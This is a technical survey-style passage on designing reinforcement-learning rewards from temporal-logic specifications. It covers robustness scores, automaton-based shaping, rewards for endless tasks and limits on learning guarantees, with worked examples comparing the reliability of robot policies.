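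The experiments used a simulated robot on small grids, where about 7% of moves went astray. Reaching a corner region within 7 steps was easy. In a harder task, the robot had to keep visiting each of two regions at least once in every 2-step window. After 2,000 training runs, the robot trained on robustness satisfied the formula 93.6% of the time, compared with 73.2% for a robot trained by the same method to maximise the probability of satisfaction. Aksaray and colleagues attribute the gap to the partial credit that robustness gives for near misses. No policy can satisfy the formula more often than one that truly maximises the probability of satisfaction, so the second robot's lower score must be due to poor learning or the approximation.

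The number of states grows quickly as the robot remembers more positions. On the second grid, which had only 16 cells, remembering three positions took 676 states, and remembering 10 would take about 479 million. Balakrishnan and colleagues criticise history-based methods for scaling poorly to tasks that need a long memory. The method in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) must store even more steps, because it also measures how far a run's timing could shift without violating the formula.

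### Scoring the whole run

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) give the robot a single reward at the end of each run, equal to the robustness of the complete run, and no rewards for individual steps. The learning algorithm tries variations on a movement and shifts towards those that score well, so it doesn't need to identify which step earned the score. The paper also makes time bounds optional, because a designer who wants a robot to put a drink in the fridge rarely knows how long each part should take.

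They first tested this on a simulated arm with three joints. When the arm had to reach one goal and avoid two obstacles, a carefully tuned distance-based reward did about as well as the robustness reward. When it had to visit three goals in order, the robustness reward did considerably better. The researchers compared all the policies by robustness, which favours policies trained to maximise it.

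The test on a real robot is more convincing. A two-armed Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the robot to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, and keep its gripper closed until then and open afterwards. Training took 80 rounds of 10 six-second attempts. Li and colleagues removed the toaster during training and penalised the gripper for entering the space it would occupy, which they had found helped learning more than restarting after each contact. This policy succeeded in all 10 trials, while a policy trained on a hand-written weighted sum never learned when to open the gripper. They tuned the weights by hand because an exhaustive search on the robot was infeasible, so better weights might have worked.

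Robustness doesn't entirely remove the need for weights. The gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, while distances were in metres. A gripper 5 units out of place would score −5 and a hand 30 centimetres from the slot would score −0.3, so the minimum would reflect only the gripper's error. Li and colleagues had to rescale the gripper's score manually, which is much like choosing a weight.

### Scoring part of a run

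When a run gets a single score at the end, every step receives equal credit or blame. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019), in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, instead score short windows of the run. For a formula of the form "always p", the program records a window, then rewards each step in it with the robustness of p from that step to the end of the window.

One test was the cart-pole problem, in which a simulated cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The usual reward is 1 for each step that the pole stays up and the cart stays on its track. A controller can exploit this by letting the cart drift slowly, as long as the run ends before the cart leaves the track. The STL formula set tighter limits on the pole's angle and the cart's position, and required the cart to slow almost to a stop. Early in training, the controller learned to balance the pole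 for longer with this reward than with the usual one.

In the other test, a simulated quadrotor had to get within 5 centimetres of a goal in 5 seconds without rotating quickly. With the formula-based reward, it learned faster and reached a higher normalised reward than with a published hand-written one. But each drone was scored by its own reward function, so the comparison doesn't show which flew better. The reward also used a window of only 100 steps of 5 milliseconds, or half a second, which is too short to check the 5-second deadline. Because the robot still maximises a sum of rewards, many good stretches can outweigh a violation, as in the example of the two runs.

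Rewarding changes in robustness avoids that last problem. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, do this for tasks that combine STL formulas in a tree. On the worked path, the robustness of the run so far goes from −3.0 to −1.5, −0.2 and finally 0.2. Without discounting, the rewards are 1.5, 1.3 and 0.4, which add up to 3.2, the difference between the final and initial robustness. This is potential-based shaping with a potential that depends on the run so far. The potential left over at the end is the final robustness, which the designer wants to maximise, so it does no harm here.

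*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) turns the formula into a timetable. If a robot must reach A and B within 160 steps, the program might schedule A for step 35 and B for step 120. It searches for promising timetables and trains a policy to follow them, with frequent rewards for approaching the current target. Across five simulated environments, including a drone and a four-legged robot, TGPO improved the success rate by an average of 31.6% over the best competing method. Meng and colleagues note that the τ-MDP handles at most two layers of time operators, while TGPO handles deeper nesting, though not "or" or "always eventually". However, TGPO's reward is again a weighted sum, with separate weights for distance, progress, success and violations.

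### Progress that earns nothing

On the last step of the worked path, the goal margin rose by 0.8 but the robustness rose by only 0.4, because the obstacle margin had become the lowest margin. Continuing to the centre of the goal would have earned the robot no more reward.

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. It matters most early in training. Suppose a robot must visit two regions and has so far come within 5 metres of one and 3 metres of the other. Its score is −5, and it could reach the nearer region without raising that score.

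Li and colleagues see the same property as an advantage, because it concentrates learning on the part of the task the robot satisfies least. This works if the robot can improve that part next. In a delivery task, that part may be reaching the destination, which the robot shouldn't approach until it has collected the parcel.

A safety violation can keep the score from reflecting any later progress. If the robot once passes 0.3 metres from the obstacle, its obstacle margin is −0.2 for the rest of the run, and its overall score can't rise above that even if it reaches the goal. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty for each further step in violation, so returning to safety still improves the robot's reward. For parts of a task that run in parallel, they also reward progress on every part. This progress reward is a potential that ends at zero, so it doesn't affect which policy is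 best.

### Higher robustness with more failures

Maximising expected robustness can also make a robot fail more often. Consider two policies:

| | Careful policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness of its runs | 0.1 every time | 1.0 in 70% of runs, −0.5 in 30% |
| Expected robustness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Probability of satisfying the formula | 100% | 70% |

A robot trained to maximise expected robustness would choose the bold policy. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) do not maximise it in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*.

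Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that a policy's probability of satisfying the formula is at least its expected score divided by the highest possible score. Their score is the final robustness after discounting and safety penalties. If the highest possible score here is 1.0, the bold policy must succeed at least 55% of the time and the careful policy at least 10%, so the safer policy gets the weaker guarantee. This problem disappears if every action has a fixed result and some run from each starting point has a positive score, because the highest-scoring policy then always satisfies the formula.

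A designer who needs a margin of only 0.1 could cap the score at that value. The careful policy would still average 0.1, while the bold one would fall to 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.08. Replacing every positive score with 1 and every negative score with 0 would make the average score equal the probability of success, but the robot would no longer get partial credit for near misses.

### Smoothed scores

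Averaging the margins lets every margin affect the score, but a plain average can be positive even when a condition has failed. For example, margins of 1, 1 and −0.5 average 0.5. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) notes that some earlier averaged scores could be positive for a run that violated its formula.

Varnai and Dimarogonas designed a weighted average that always has the right sign. Let m be the lowest of the parts' scores ρᵢ, and let xᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m. If m is negative, the score for "and" is:

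m × Σ e^((1 + ν)xᵢ) / Σ e^(νxᵢ)

The weakest part has the most weight, and a larger ν brings the score closer to the ordinary minimum. With two parts at −1 and ν = 3, the score is −1. If one part improves to −0.6, the score rises to about −0.92, while the minimum would stay at −1. But as that part improves further, the score falls back towards −1, so the robot can lose reward by making progress. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that any score with the properties they wanted has this drawback.

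They also prove that no score can be smooth everywhere, have the right sign, and equal the common margin when all parts have the same margin. The score must be 0 when one part's margin is 0 and the other's is positive, so if both start at 0, raising only one leaves the score unchanged. If the score were smooth, raising both by the same tiny amount would then have almost no effect either, yet the score is supposed to rise by that amount.

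In their test, a simulated robot had to keep visiting two regions, each at least once every 4 seconds. Among successful training runs, those that used the new score needed 20–25% fewer training rounds to succeed than those that used the minimum. The table shows how often training found a workable solution, with different amounts of help from a controller that steered the robot towards the regions. Each figure comes from 25 runs.

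| Score | No help | Weak help | Strong help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier average-based score | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New weighted average | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Without help, the new score succeeded in 15 runs and the minimum in 21, a gap that could be due to chance. The earlier average did much worse, so making every part count isn't enough by itself.

Bozkurt and colleagues combine smoothing with an automaton that has clocks. For example, if a robot must return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to a target, a visit can start a new clock, and the robot's state includes the clocks still running. Conditions near their thresholds count as partly true. In the paper's example, a robot exactly on a region's boundary counts as half inside. The automaton can therefore be partly in several states at once, and the reward at each step is proportional to the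 share of the automaton that is in accepting states.

The paper proves that a policy with the maximum return of 1 always satisfies the formula. That return requires the full reward at every step, so the guarantee is of little use for a task in which the robot must travel before its automaton accepts.

The experiments simulated a cart-pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. In the simpler task, a chosen part of the robot had to visit two target zones in order and stay within safe limits. The competing methods received ordinary robustness as a reward at each step and relied on stored observations or a neural network with memory. The new method quickly reached a 100% success rate and beat them on every system except one arm, where they did about as well. When the task also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, the competing methods' success rates fell sharply, while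 the new method's stayed at or near the best possible.

Smoothing probably wasn't the main reason. A version of the new method with strict yes-or-no conditions satisfied the formulas about as often, though usually by smaller margins.

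## Turning a task automaton into frequent rewards

Rewarding a robot only when it satisfies its specification makes the best policy the one most likely to succeed, but it gives the robot no guidance on long routes. Suppose a robot on a 25-by-25 grid has to visit regions A, B and C in that order, each in a different corner. Even with diagonal moves, it needs at least 19 moves to get from A to B and another 19 to get from B to C. A robot that moves at random will almost never complete this sequence and receive a reward to learn from.

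The automaton records how much of the task remains, so designers can also use it to reward progress. They usually define a potential on the product MDP, which pairs the robot's position with the automaton's state, and reward the robot for changes in that potential. These rewards leave the best policy unchanged if the potential is zero wherever a run ends, a condition that two influential versions don't meet.

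### Counting the transitions left

Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, measure progress by d(q), the smallest number of transitions from automaton state q to the accepting state. A state from which the robot can no longer succeed gets the value d_max, which is one more than the largest d(q) among the other states. The potential is 1 in the accepting state. Everywhere else it is

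P(q) = κ × (d(q₀) − d(q)) / (d_max − 1)

where q₀ is the starting state and κ is a small number that the designer chooses. The reward for each move is the change in P. For "A, then B, then C" with κ = 0.3, the rewards are:

| Automaton state | Transitions left | Potential | Reward on entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need A (start) | 3 | 0 | – |
| Need B | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Need C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Done | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

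Without discounting, a run's return equals its final potential. A completed run returns 1, and a run that stops at "Need C" returns 0.2. This partial credit can give a less reliable policy a higher average return. Suppose the task also has a "Failed" state with potential −0.1. A policy that succeeds in 60% of runs and otherwise ends in "Failed" averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.56. A policy that succeeds in only 50% of runs but otherwise stops at "Need C" averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60.

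Lavaei and colleagues prove that this can't happen if κ is smaller than the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best. In the example, any κ below 0.1 is safe. But a designer seldom knows the gap before training, and a smaller κ also shrinks the rewards for progress.

In a test of the method, a simulated BMW 320i had to steer around an accident on a two-lane highway. The car never succeeded in 10,000 training episodes without shaping, but learned a convincing manoeuvre in under 5,000 with it. It's not clear that rewards for progress made the difference, because a task of reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle needs only three automaton states: start, done and failed. With that automaton, the potential would add nothing to the acceptance reward except a penalty of κ for crashing.

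The method's main weakness is that the potential changes only when the automaton changes state. On the 25-by-25 grid, the robot would earn nothing until it happened to enter A, and then nothing more until it happened to enter B.

### Measuring the distance to the next region

Balakrishnan and colleagues use distances to fill these gaps. The transitions of their symbolic automaton have conditions on the robot's coordinates, such as "x ≥ 4 and y ≥ 4", instead of propositions such as "the robot is at A". A program can therefore calculate how far the robot is from meeting the next condition.

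Their potential Φ(s, q) estimates the distance left to the end of the task. It adds two parts:

1. **The distance to the next region.** This runs from the robot's position to the nearest point that meets the next condition.
2. **The distances between later regions.** For each pair of consecutive regions, the program finds the point in either region that is farthest from the other region, and measures the distance from there. Mathematicians call this the Hausdorff distance.

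If the automaton offers several ways forward, the program uses the one with the smallest total. In accepting states, Φ is zero. The reward for a move is

R + Φ(s, q) − Φ(s′, q′)

where R is a fixed success reward on entering an accepting state and zero otherwise. The signs are the reverse of those in the usual shaping formula because Φ falls as the robot makes progress. There is no discount factor, because the method maximises the undiscounted return over a limited number of steps.

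The later conference version, by Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata* (2023), gives conditions for an "A, then B, then C" task:

- A: x ≥ 4 and y ≥ 4
- B: x ≥ 4 and y ≤ 1
- C: x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 4

Suppose both coordinates run from 0 to 5, distance is measured as columns plus rows, and the robot is at (2, 1). Region A is 2 columns and 3 rows away, a distance of 5. The distance between A and B is 4, because the points of A in the top row are 4 rows from B. The distance between B and C is 8, because the corner (5, 0) is 4 columns and 4 rows from the nearest point of C. The potential is therefore 5 + 4 + 8 = 17.

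At the same position, the potential is lower if the robot has already done part of the task:

| Still to visit | Distance to next region | Distances between later regions | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 4 + 8 | 17 |
| B, C | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If the robot has not yet visited A, a diagonal step to (3, 2) gives a reward of 2, and stepping back gives −2. If it has already visited A, the step to (3, 2) gives no reward, because (3, 2) is no closer to B.

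The potential is a rough estimate. The shortest route from (2, 1) through all three regions has length 14, not 17. The 2023 version calls the distances between later regions underestimates, but measuring from the farthest point can make them too long, as it does here. The method also ignores walls. Neither error would change the best policy if the potential met the condition at the end of a run, but both can slow learning.

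A designer could instead store the distance in the automaton. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) describes numeric reward machines that can do this, but only with discrete, bounded numbers, because a continuous distance would require infinitely many states. These machines also provide no intermediate guidance by themselves.

### Four tasks on grids

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their reward with Q-learning on four grid tasks. The robot could move in eight directions or stand still. With probability 0.1 it slipped and moved in one of the two neighbouring directions. They trained five robots with each reward, and at regular intervals ran each robot's current policy 100 times to estimate its acceptance probability.

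The experiments compared the proposed reward with the sparse acceptance reward and the automaton-only reward from Lavaei and colleagues. The two smaller grids also included the τ-MDP, which stores recent positions and bases its reward on robustness, but it needed too many states for the larger grids.

| Task | Grid | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a corner region within 15 steps | 6×6 | The distance-based reward was the fastest to reach an acceptance probability of 1 |
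| Visit two cells within 5 steps of each other, over 15 steps | 4×4 | The automaton-only reward did poorly |
| Visit A, then B, then C | 25×25 | Only the distance-based reward led to useful learning |
| Visit A, B and D, or C and D | 16×16, with obstacles | The distance-based and sparse rewards did well; the automaton-only reward did poorly |

In the first task, the automaton-only reward performed exactly like the sparse one. The automaton enforces the deadline with a separate state for each time step, but each is a single transition from acceptance, so the potential stays the same until the robot arrives. The τ-MDP came second, with less stable results. In the patrolling task, it did badly when the robot had to remember a few more steps.

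The 25-by-25 task provides the strongest evidence for the distance-based reward. In 50,000 training epochs, robots with the sparse and automaton-only rewards learned nothing useful, while robots with the distance-based reward found successful routes relatively quickly. The distance-based reward used more information than the other two because it included the exact positions of the regions, but a designer who can write the conditions on the coordinates already has that information.

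In the branching task, the automaton-only reward drew robots towards the longer route. At the start, the shortest path through the automaton has two transitions, C and then D. Reaching A earns no reward because the robot still needs two transitions, B and then D, whereas reaching C leaves only one and earns a reward immediately. Obstacles made the route through C much longer than the one through A and B, and the 2023 version calls the route through C unfeasible.

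Without discounting, the automaton-only reward gives the same total for completing either route, so the longer one is no better in itself. But it misleads the robot during learning by rewarding the first stage of one route and not the other. If the robot reaches C and then runs out of time on the way to D, it keeps the credit for C, which also makes the wrong route more attractive. The sparse reward did well on this task because it gives all unfinished runs the same reward.

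### Runs that stop before the task is done

Balakrishnan and colleagues state that their shaping leaves the maximum acceptance probability unchanged, and cite the theorem of Ng and colleagues as proof. But their potential is zero only in accepting states, and a run also stops when it reaches the maximum number of steps. Adding up the rewards gives a return of

success reward (if accepted) + Φ(start) − Φ(end)

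The last term is zero for a successful run. For any other run, it is the estimated distance left when time ran out, so the return depends on both whether the robot succeeded and how close it came.

Suppose the success reward is 10. One policy succeeds more often, but its failed runs end far from the goal. Another succeeds less often, but its failed runs end nearby. Leaving out Φ(start), which is the same for both, the returns are:

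| | More reliable policy | Near-miss policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Distance left in failed runs | 9 | 1 |
| Return with the published reward | 6 − 0.4 × 9 = 2.4 | 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 |
| Return with a final potential of zero | 6 | 5 |

The near-miss policy earns more under the published reward, so the claim is false in general. A success reward of 10 isn't unreasonably small. The 2023 version, which repeats the claim, says designers usually set the success reward to the largest distance in the space, which is 10 on a 6-by-6 grid when distance is columns plus rows. In this example, the more reliable policy earns more only if the success reward is above 31.

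The claim holds in some cases. No run can return more than the success reward plus Φ(start), so a policy that always succeeds is still optimal. The ranking of policies is also correct if every failed run ends with the same potential. An automaton with a deadline could ensure this by sending every late run to a "reject" state with one fixed potential. However, the published formula gives no finite potential for a state from which the robot can't succeed, so the programmer has to choose one.

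The automaton for the 25-by-25 task has no reject state, so failed runs can end at many different distances. This is also the task where the distance-based reward succeeded most clearly. The experiment shows that the reward helped robots learn the task, but it does not show that the reward led them to the most reliable policy. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared the rewards only with one another, not with the best achievable acceptance probability.

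Discounting can shrink the leftover term. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* used exact discounted shaping with γ = 0.99 in its grid experiments, where runs could last 324 steps. A potential left over at the time limit was therefore multiplied by 0.99³²⁴, or about 0.04. With a 15-step limit, the factor would be 0.86.

Setting the final potential to zero, as Grześ proposes, fixes the problem completely. In the example, a failed run that ends at distance 9 would receive a reward of about 9 on its last step, while one that ends at distance 1 would receive about 1. These rewards cancel the advantage that the near-miss policy gained by getting closer.

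The correction has two drawbacks. First, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out, it makes the potential depend on time. The same cell might have a potential of 9 on step 14 and 0 on step 15, so the robot can learn exact values only if its state includes the time. Second, if the only ordinary reward is for success, all failed runs have the same return. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) argues that the robot then has no lasting incentive to explore near the goal. Its method keeps nonzero final potentials to speed up learning, even though this may change the best policy.

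### Partial credit when the robot can't always finish

Some designers want the robot to do as much of a task as it can, even if it can't reliably finish. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, start with a progress reward for this purpose and show how it can go wrong. Their robot has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. Each flag it needs earns 1, and γ = 0.9. The robot can:

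- collect the blue flag after 10 steps and run out of time, for a return of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39
- collect the orange flag after 16 steps and the blue one 4 steps later, for a return of 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.34
- go straight to the yellow flag and end the run after 5 steps, for a return of 0

The first option has the highest return, although the second completes the task. Kwon and colleagues then add a penalty for each step that leaves the automaton state unchanged. With this penalty, the returns are −1.15, −1.33 and −0.69, so the best policy is to fail as quickly as possible. This is the same fault that made a robot drive into a wall to escape its step penalties.

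They solve this by revising the reward during training. At regular intervals, the program checks how often the robot completes the task. If the success rate is too low, it finds the automaton state closest to acceptance that the current policy reaches. It then adds a large number to the distance-to-acceptance of that state and of every state at least as far from acceptance.

In the flag example, the distance is 2 with no flags, 1 with one flag and 0 with both. Adding 100 to the nonzero distances changes them to 102 and 101. If the reward is still the reduction in distance, the first flag still earns 1, but the second earns 101. Collecting one flag still returns 0.39, while collecting both returns about 13.8, so completing the task becomes the best of the three options.

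Kwon and colleagues tested the method on discrete and continuous tasks. It generally learned earlier and completed more tasks than the alternatives, including reward machines with potential-based shaping. Unlike choosing κ, using the method doesn't require the designer to know in advance how hard each stage will be. But it has its own settings, including the size of the increase and the success rate that triggers it.

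### Following a planned path through obstacles

A robot rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to a goal can get stuck in a dead end, even when an automaton supplies the right order of goals. Cai, Aasi and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Exploration*, use a path planner to avoid this in spaces crowded with obstacles. The planner, RRT*, joins random points into a tree of collision-free lines and shortens the routes as it adds points. It needs a map but no model of how the robot moves, so the robot must still learn to drive or fly.

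For a single goal, the reward works as follows:

1. RRT* finds a short path, and the program places a ball around each point on it.
2. The robot earns a fixed reward when it enters a ball closer to the goal, along the path, than any it has entered before in that run.
3. It earns a much larger reward at the goal and a penalty for hitting an obstacle.

The robot can't collect more reward by circling, because each ball gives a reward at most once. The reward depends on which balls the robot has already entered, so the program adds the number of the entered ball furthest along the path to the robot's state. The robot is allowed to skip balls because a car might be unable to follow the planned path exactly.

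For a longer task, the planner searches for a path that also takes the automaton to an accepting state. For a task that never ends, such as visiting three regions repeatedly, the path finishes in a loop. The program cuts the path wherever the automaton changes state, trains a separate policy for each piece, and then runs the policies one after another.

Cai and colleagues tested this on a simulated car and a simulated quadrotor, with tasks of up to 12 goal regions. In 200 trials, the policies learned for each subtask had an average success rate of 100% on all eight listed combinations of robot and task. A reward based only on temporal logic had a success rate of 0%, as did a method that used the planned path but trained one policy for the whole task.

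The second comparison shows that the planned path wasn't enough without dividing the task. It doesn't show how much the path added once the task was divided. To measure that, the researchers would also have had to report success rates for a divided task with an ordinary distance reward.

Their theorem is also much weaker than these results. It guarantees only that the best policy has a nonzero probability of reaching the goal safely if the goal reward is sufficiently larger than the reward for each ball, so a policy that succeeded once in a thousand runs would satisfy it.

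As with the other methods, credit for unfinished runs can favour a less reliable policy. Suppose there are 30 balls worth 1 each and the goal is worth 100. Without discounting, a policy that succeeds in 60% of runs, and otherwise times out before the first ball, has an expected return of 0.6 × 130 = 78. A policy that succeeds in 50% of runs, and otherwise times out after collecting every ball, has an expected return of 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 30 = 80. The goal would have to be worth more than 120 for the more reliable policy to have the higher expected return.

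### Estimating progress from images

A robot that relies on a camera may not have the coordinates needed to compute these distances. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates progress with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model estimates which propositions are true in each image and how close the robot is to making others true.

The potential combines the value of the current automaton state with the value of the next one. If the current state is worth 0.5, the next is worth 0.9, and the model estimates that the robot is a quarter of the way there, the potential is 0.6. It therefore rises between transitions, as the distance-based potential does.

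On an 8-by-8 grid, rewards based only on the automaton led to faster learning than the sparse reward. Adding the estimates of progress sometimes sped up early learning further, but errors in the estimates could lower the final success rate.

Across 12 tasks in three simulated environments, including one with a robot arm, adding the estimates lowered the average success rate on seven tasks, raised it on one and left it unchanged on four. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. The robots in these tests learned from recorded runs, so they didn't have to find the goals by trial and error. That may be why guidance between transitions mattered much less than it did on the 25-by-25 grid.

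Parac and colleagues traced some misleading rewards to their method of combining progress estimates. When a transition requires two things at once, they use the lower of the two estimates. Suppose the robot has to reach a red triangle and is standing between a red circle and a blue triangle. It is close to something red and to a triangle, so both estimates might be 0.9. The combined estimate would also be 0.9, even if the only red triangle were on the far side of the grid.

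## Where temporal-logic specifications fail

A reward of 1 on acceptance works for a task that ends, but a patrol goes on indefinitely. In LTL, "keep visiting the checkpoint forever" is written G F checkpoint, and no finite run can prove that a robot satisfies it, because the robot might stop visiting it later. The designer therefore has to reward events during the run, and an early method of doing this could make the wrong policy optimal.

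### Rewards for endless tasks

An automaton for infinite runs accepts or rejects a run based on which states it visits infinitely often. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets, and each pair has a set of good states and a set of bad states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits good states infinitely often and bad states only finitely often.

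Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, turned each Rabin pair into a reward function on the product MDP and computed a policy for each. The reward is positive in good states, negative in bad states, and zero elsewhere. According to the paper's theorem, if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, the method will find such a policy for at least one pair, given a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1.

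Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) disproved this with two small grids in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The first has four cells in a square. The robot starts in one corner, the two neighbouring cells could be docks, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The robot must eventually stay at one of the docks for good. It can rest or move, but a move takes it to one of the two adjacent cells at random.

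Moving once and then resting always succeeds. But each dock has its own Rabin pair, and under the reward for dock 1, resting at dock 2 counts as failure. A robot that lands at dock 2 therefore moves again. If both directions are equally likely, half of these moves return it to the start and half take it into the forbidden cell. Its probability x of reaching dock 1 satisfies

x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × x

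which gives x = 2/3. The best policy under either reward fails in a third of runs, although a policy that never fails exists.

The second grid shows that rewarding each visit can go wrong even with a single pair. Hahn and colleagues illustrate the problem using two policies. One reaches an accepting transition every ten steps forever. The other reaches one at every step in half its runs and never reaches one in the rest. The first policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5, yet a reward of 1 per visit averages 0.1 per step for the first and 0.5 for the second. If the first policy's visits begin on the tenth step, no discount factor reverses that order.

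In their correction, each accepting transition of the automaton has probability 1 − ζ of ending the run with a reward of 1, where ζ is a number just below 1. The robot maximises its probability of collecting this reward, without discounting. A robot that patrols for ever is certain to collect it eventually, however rarely it reaches the checkpoint. Hahn and colleagues also replaced the Rabin automaton with a type of Büchi automaton that has only one set of accepting transitions, so the designer doesn't have to choose between pairs.

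The chance that the coin ends the run must be small, or a robot can collect the reward before it abandons the patrol. The table compares two policies, one that visits the checkpoint 20 times and then stops, and another that patrols forever in half its runs and never visits the checkpoint in the rest.

| ζ | Stops after 20 visits | Patrols for ever in half of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
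| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Hahn and colleagues prove that every ζ above some threshold gives the right policy. They tested the method on 21 small models, and a separate program with full access to each model confirmed the learned success probabilities. In one model, one path had many accepting transitions but led to a dead end, while the other had none until it reached a lasting loop. With a low ζ, Q-learning rated the two paths equally, and the resulting policy chose between them at random. In theory any ζ should have worked, because the second path always succeeds, but the learned values were too close to tell apart.

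### Discounting and late success

Ordinary discounting can also favour an unreliable policy that starts patrolling early. Suppose a reliable policy takes 100 steps to reach its patrol route and then earns 1 at every step for ever. An unreliable policy starts earning at once, but in 40% of runs it breaks down immediately and earns nothing.

| γ | Reliable policy | Hasty policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 36.6 | 60 |
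| 0.999 | 904.8 | 600 |

The reliable policy has the higher return only if γ¹⁰⁰ is above 0.6, which requires a discount factor above about 0.995.

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) removes this fault by discounting only when the robot visits an accepting state. At γ = 0.99, the returns are then 100 and 60, however long the reliable robot takes to start. Jackermeier and Abate extended the theory behind this method to robots that train on many formulas. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues use two discount factors, with the heavier discount on accepting states, and demonstrate the method on two motion-planning tasks.

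Eventual discounting and the coin toss are closely related. With eventual discounting, k visits to the checkpoint earn

1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

With the coin toss, a robot that makes k visits collects the reward with probability 1 − ζᵏ. If γ and ζ are equal, this probability and the return under eventual discounting differ only by a constant factor, so they rank policies identically. Eventual discounting therefore also overvalues a patrol that stops after 20 visits if γ is too low.

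How close to 1 these numbers must be depends on transition probabilities that the robot doesn't know, so in practice designers pick a large default value, as Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. The paper also proves that ordinary discounting has no safe setting, even for the simple task "eventually reach the goal". For any reward machine and discount factor, there is an environment where the policy that earns the most discounted reward is not the one most likely to reach the goal. The proof uses an environment where the certain route is so slow that a faster, less certain one earns more.

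### Rare transitions and learning guarantees

Even with a correct reward, a robot may need unlimited experience to learn the right policy. For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy within ε of the best after a number of trials that depends only on ε, δ and the size of the problem.

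Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula allows a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Be at A for the next two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never hit an obstacle" do not. In concurrent work, Alur and colleagues prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas, such as the obstacle example.

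The difficulty comes from rare transitions. Suppose a robot stands at a closed gate with two buttons. Each press of the right button opens the gate with probability p, and each press of the wrong one locks it for good with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. Always pressing the right button reaches the goal with certainty, and always pressing the wrong one never does. But until some press has an effect, the robot has no evidence about which is which. Yang and colleagues show that the number of trials N must satisfy

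N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

To be 90% sure of choosing correctly, the robot needs 16 presses if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because p could be even smaller, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough for every gate. In experiments with several published algorithms, the number of trials needed also rose steeply as p fell.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible environment, but learning may still succeed in a particular one. A designer who knows that p is at least 0.001 can plan for 1,609 presses.

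Setting a deadline restores the guarantee, because the robot then succeeds or fails within a fixed number of steps. This works partly because the deadline makes choosing the wrong button matter less. If the robot has 100 steps and p is 0.001, even the right button opens the gate in only 9.5% of runs, so either button satisfies a guarantee to within 10 percentage points.

Another option is to discount the logic itself. One version is Geometric LTL, whose operators expire at random. Alur, Bastani and colleagues study another in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023). Their version removes the sensitivity to tiny changes in probability, and under certain conditions a reward machine can turn it into an ordinary discounted reward. But discounting changes what a formula means, since a discounted formula can favor a policy that may succeed quickly over one that is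 certain to succeed later.

In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) keep the original meaning but require the ε-recurrence time T as extra information. Under any fixed policy, a robot eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Whichever policy it follows, the robot has a probability of at least 1 − ε of visiting every state in such a set twice within T steps. For the gate with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, T is about 2,300.

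The algorithm works as follows:

1. It assumes that any action the robot has tried fewer than k times leads to success.
2. It computes the best policy under that assumption, which sends the robot towards actions it hasn't tried enough.
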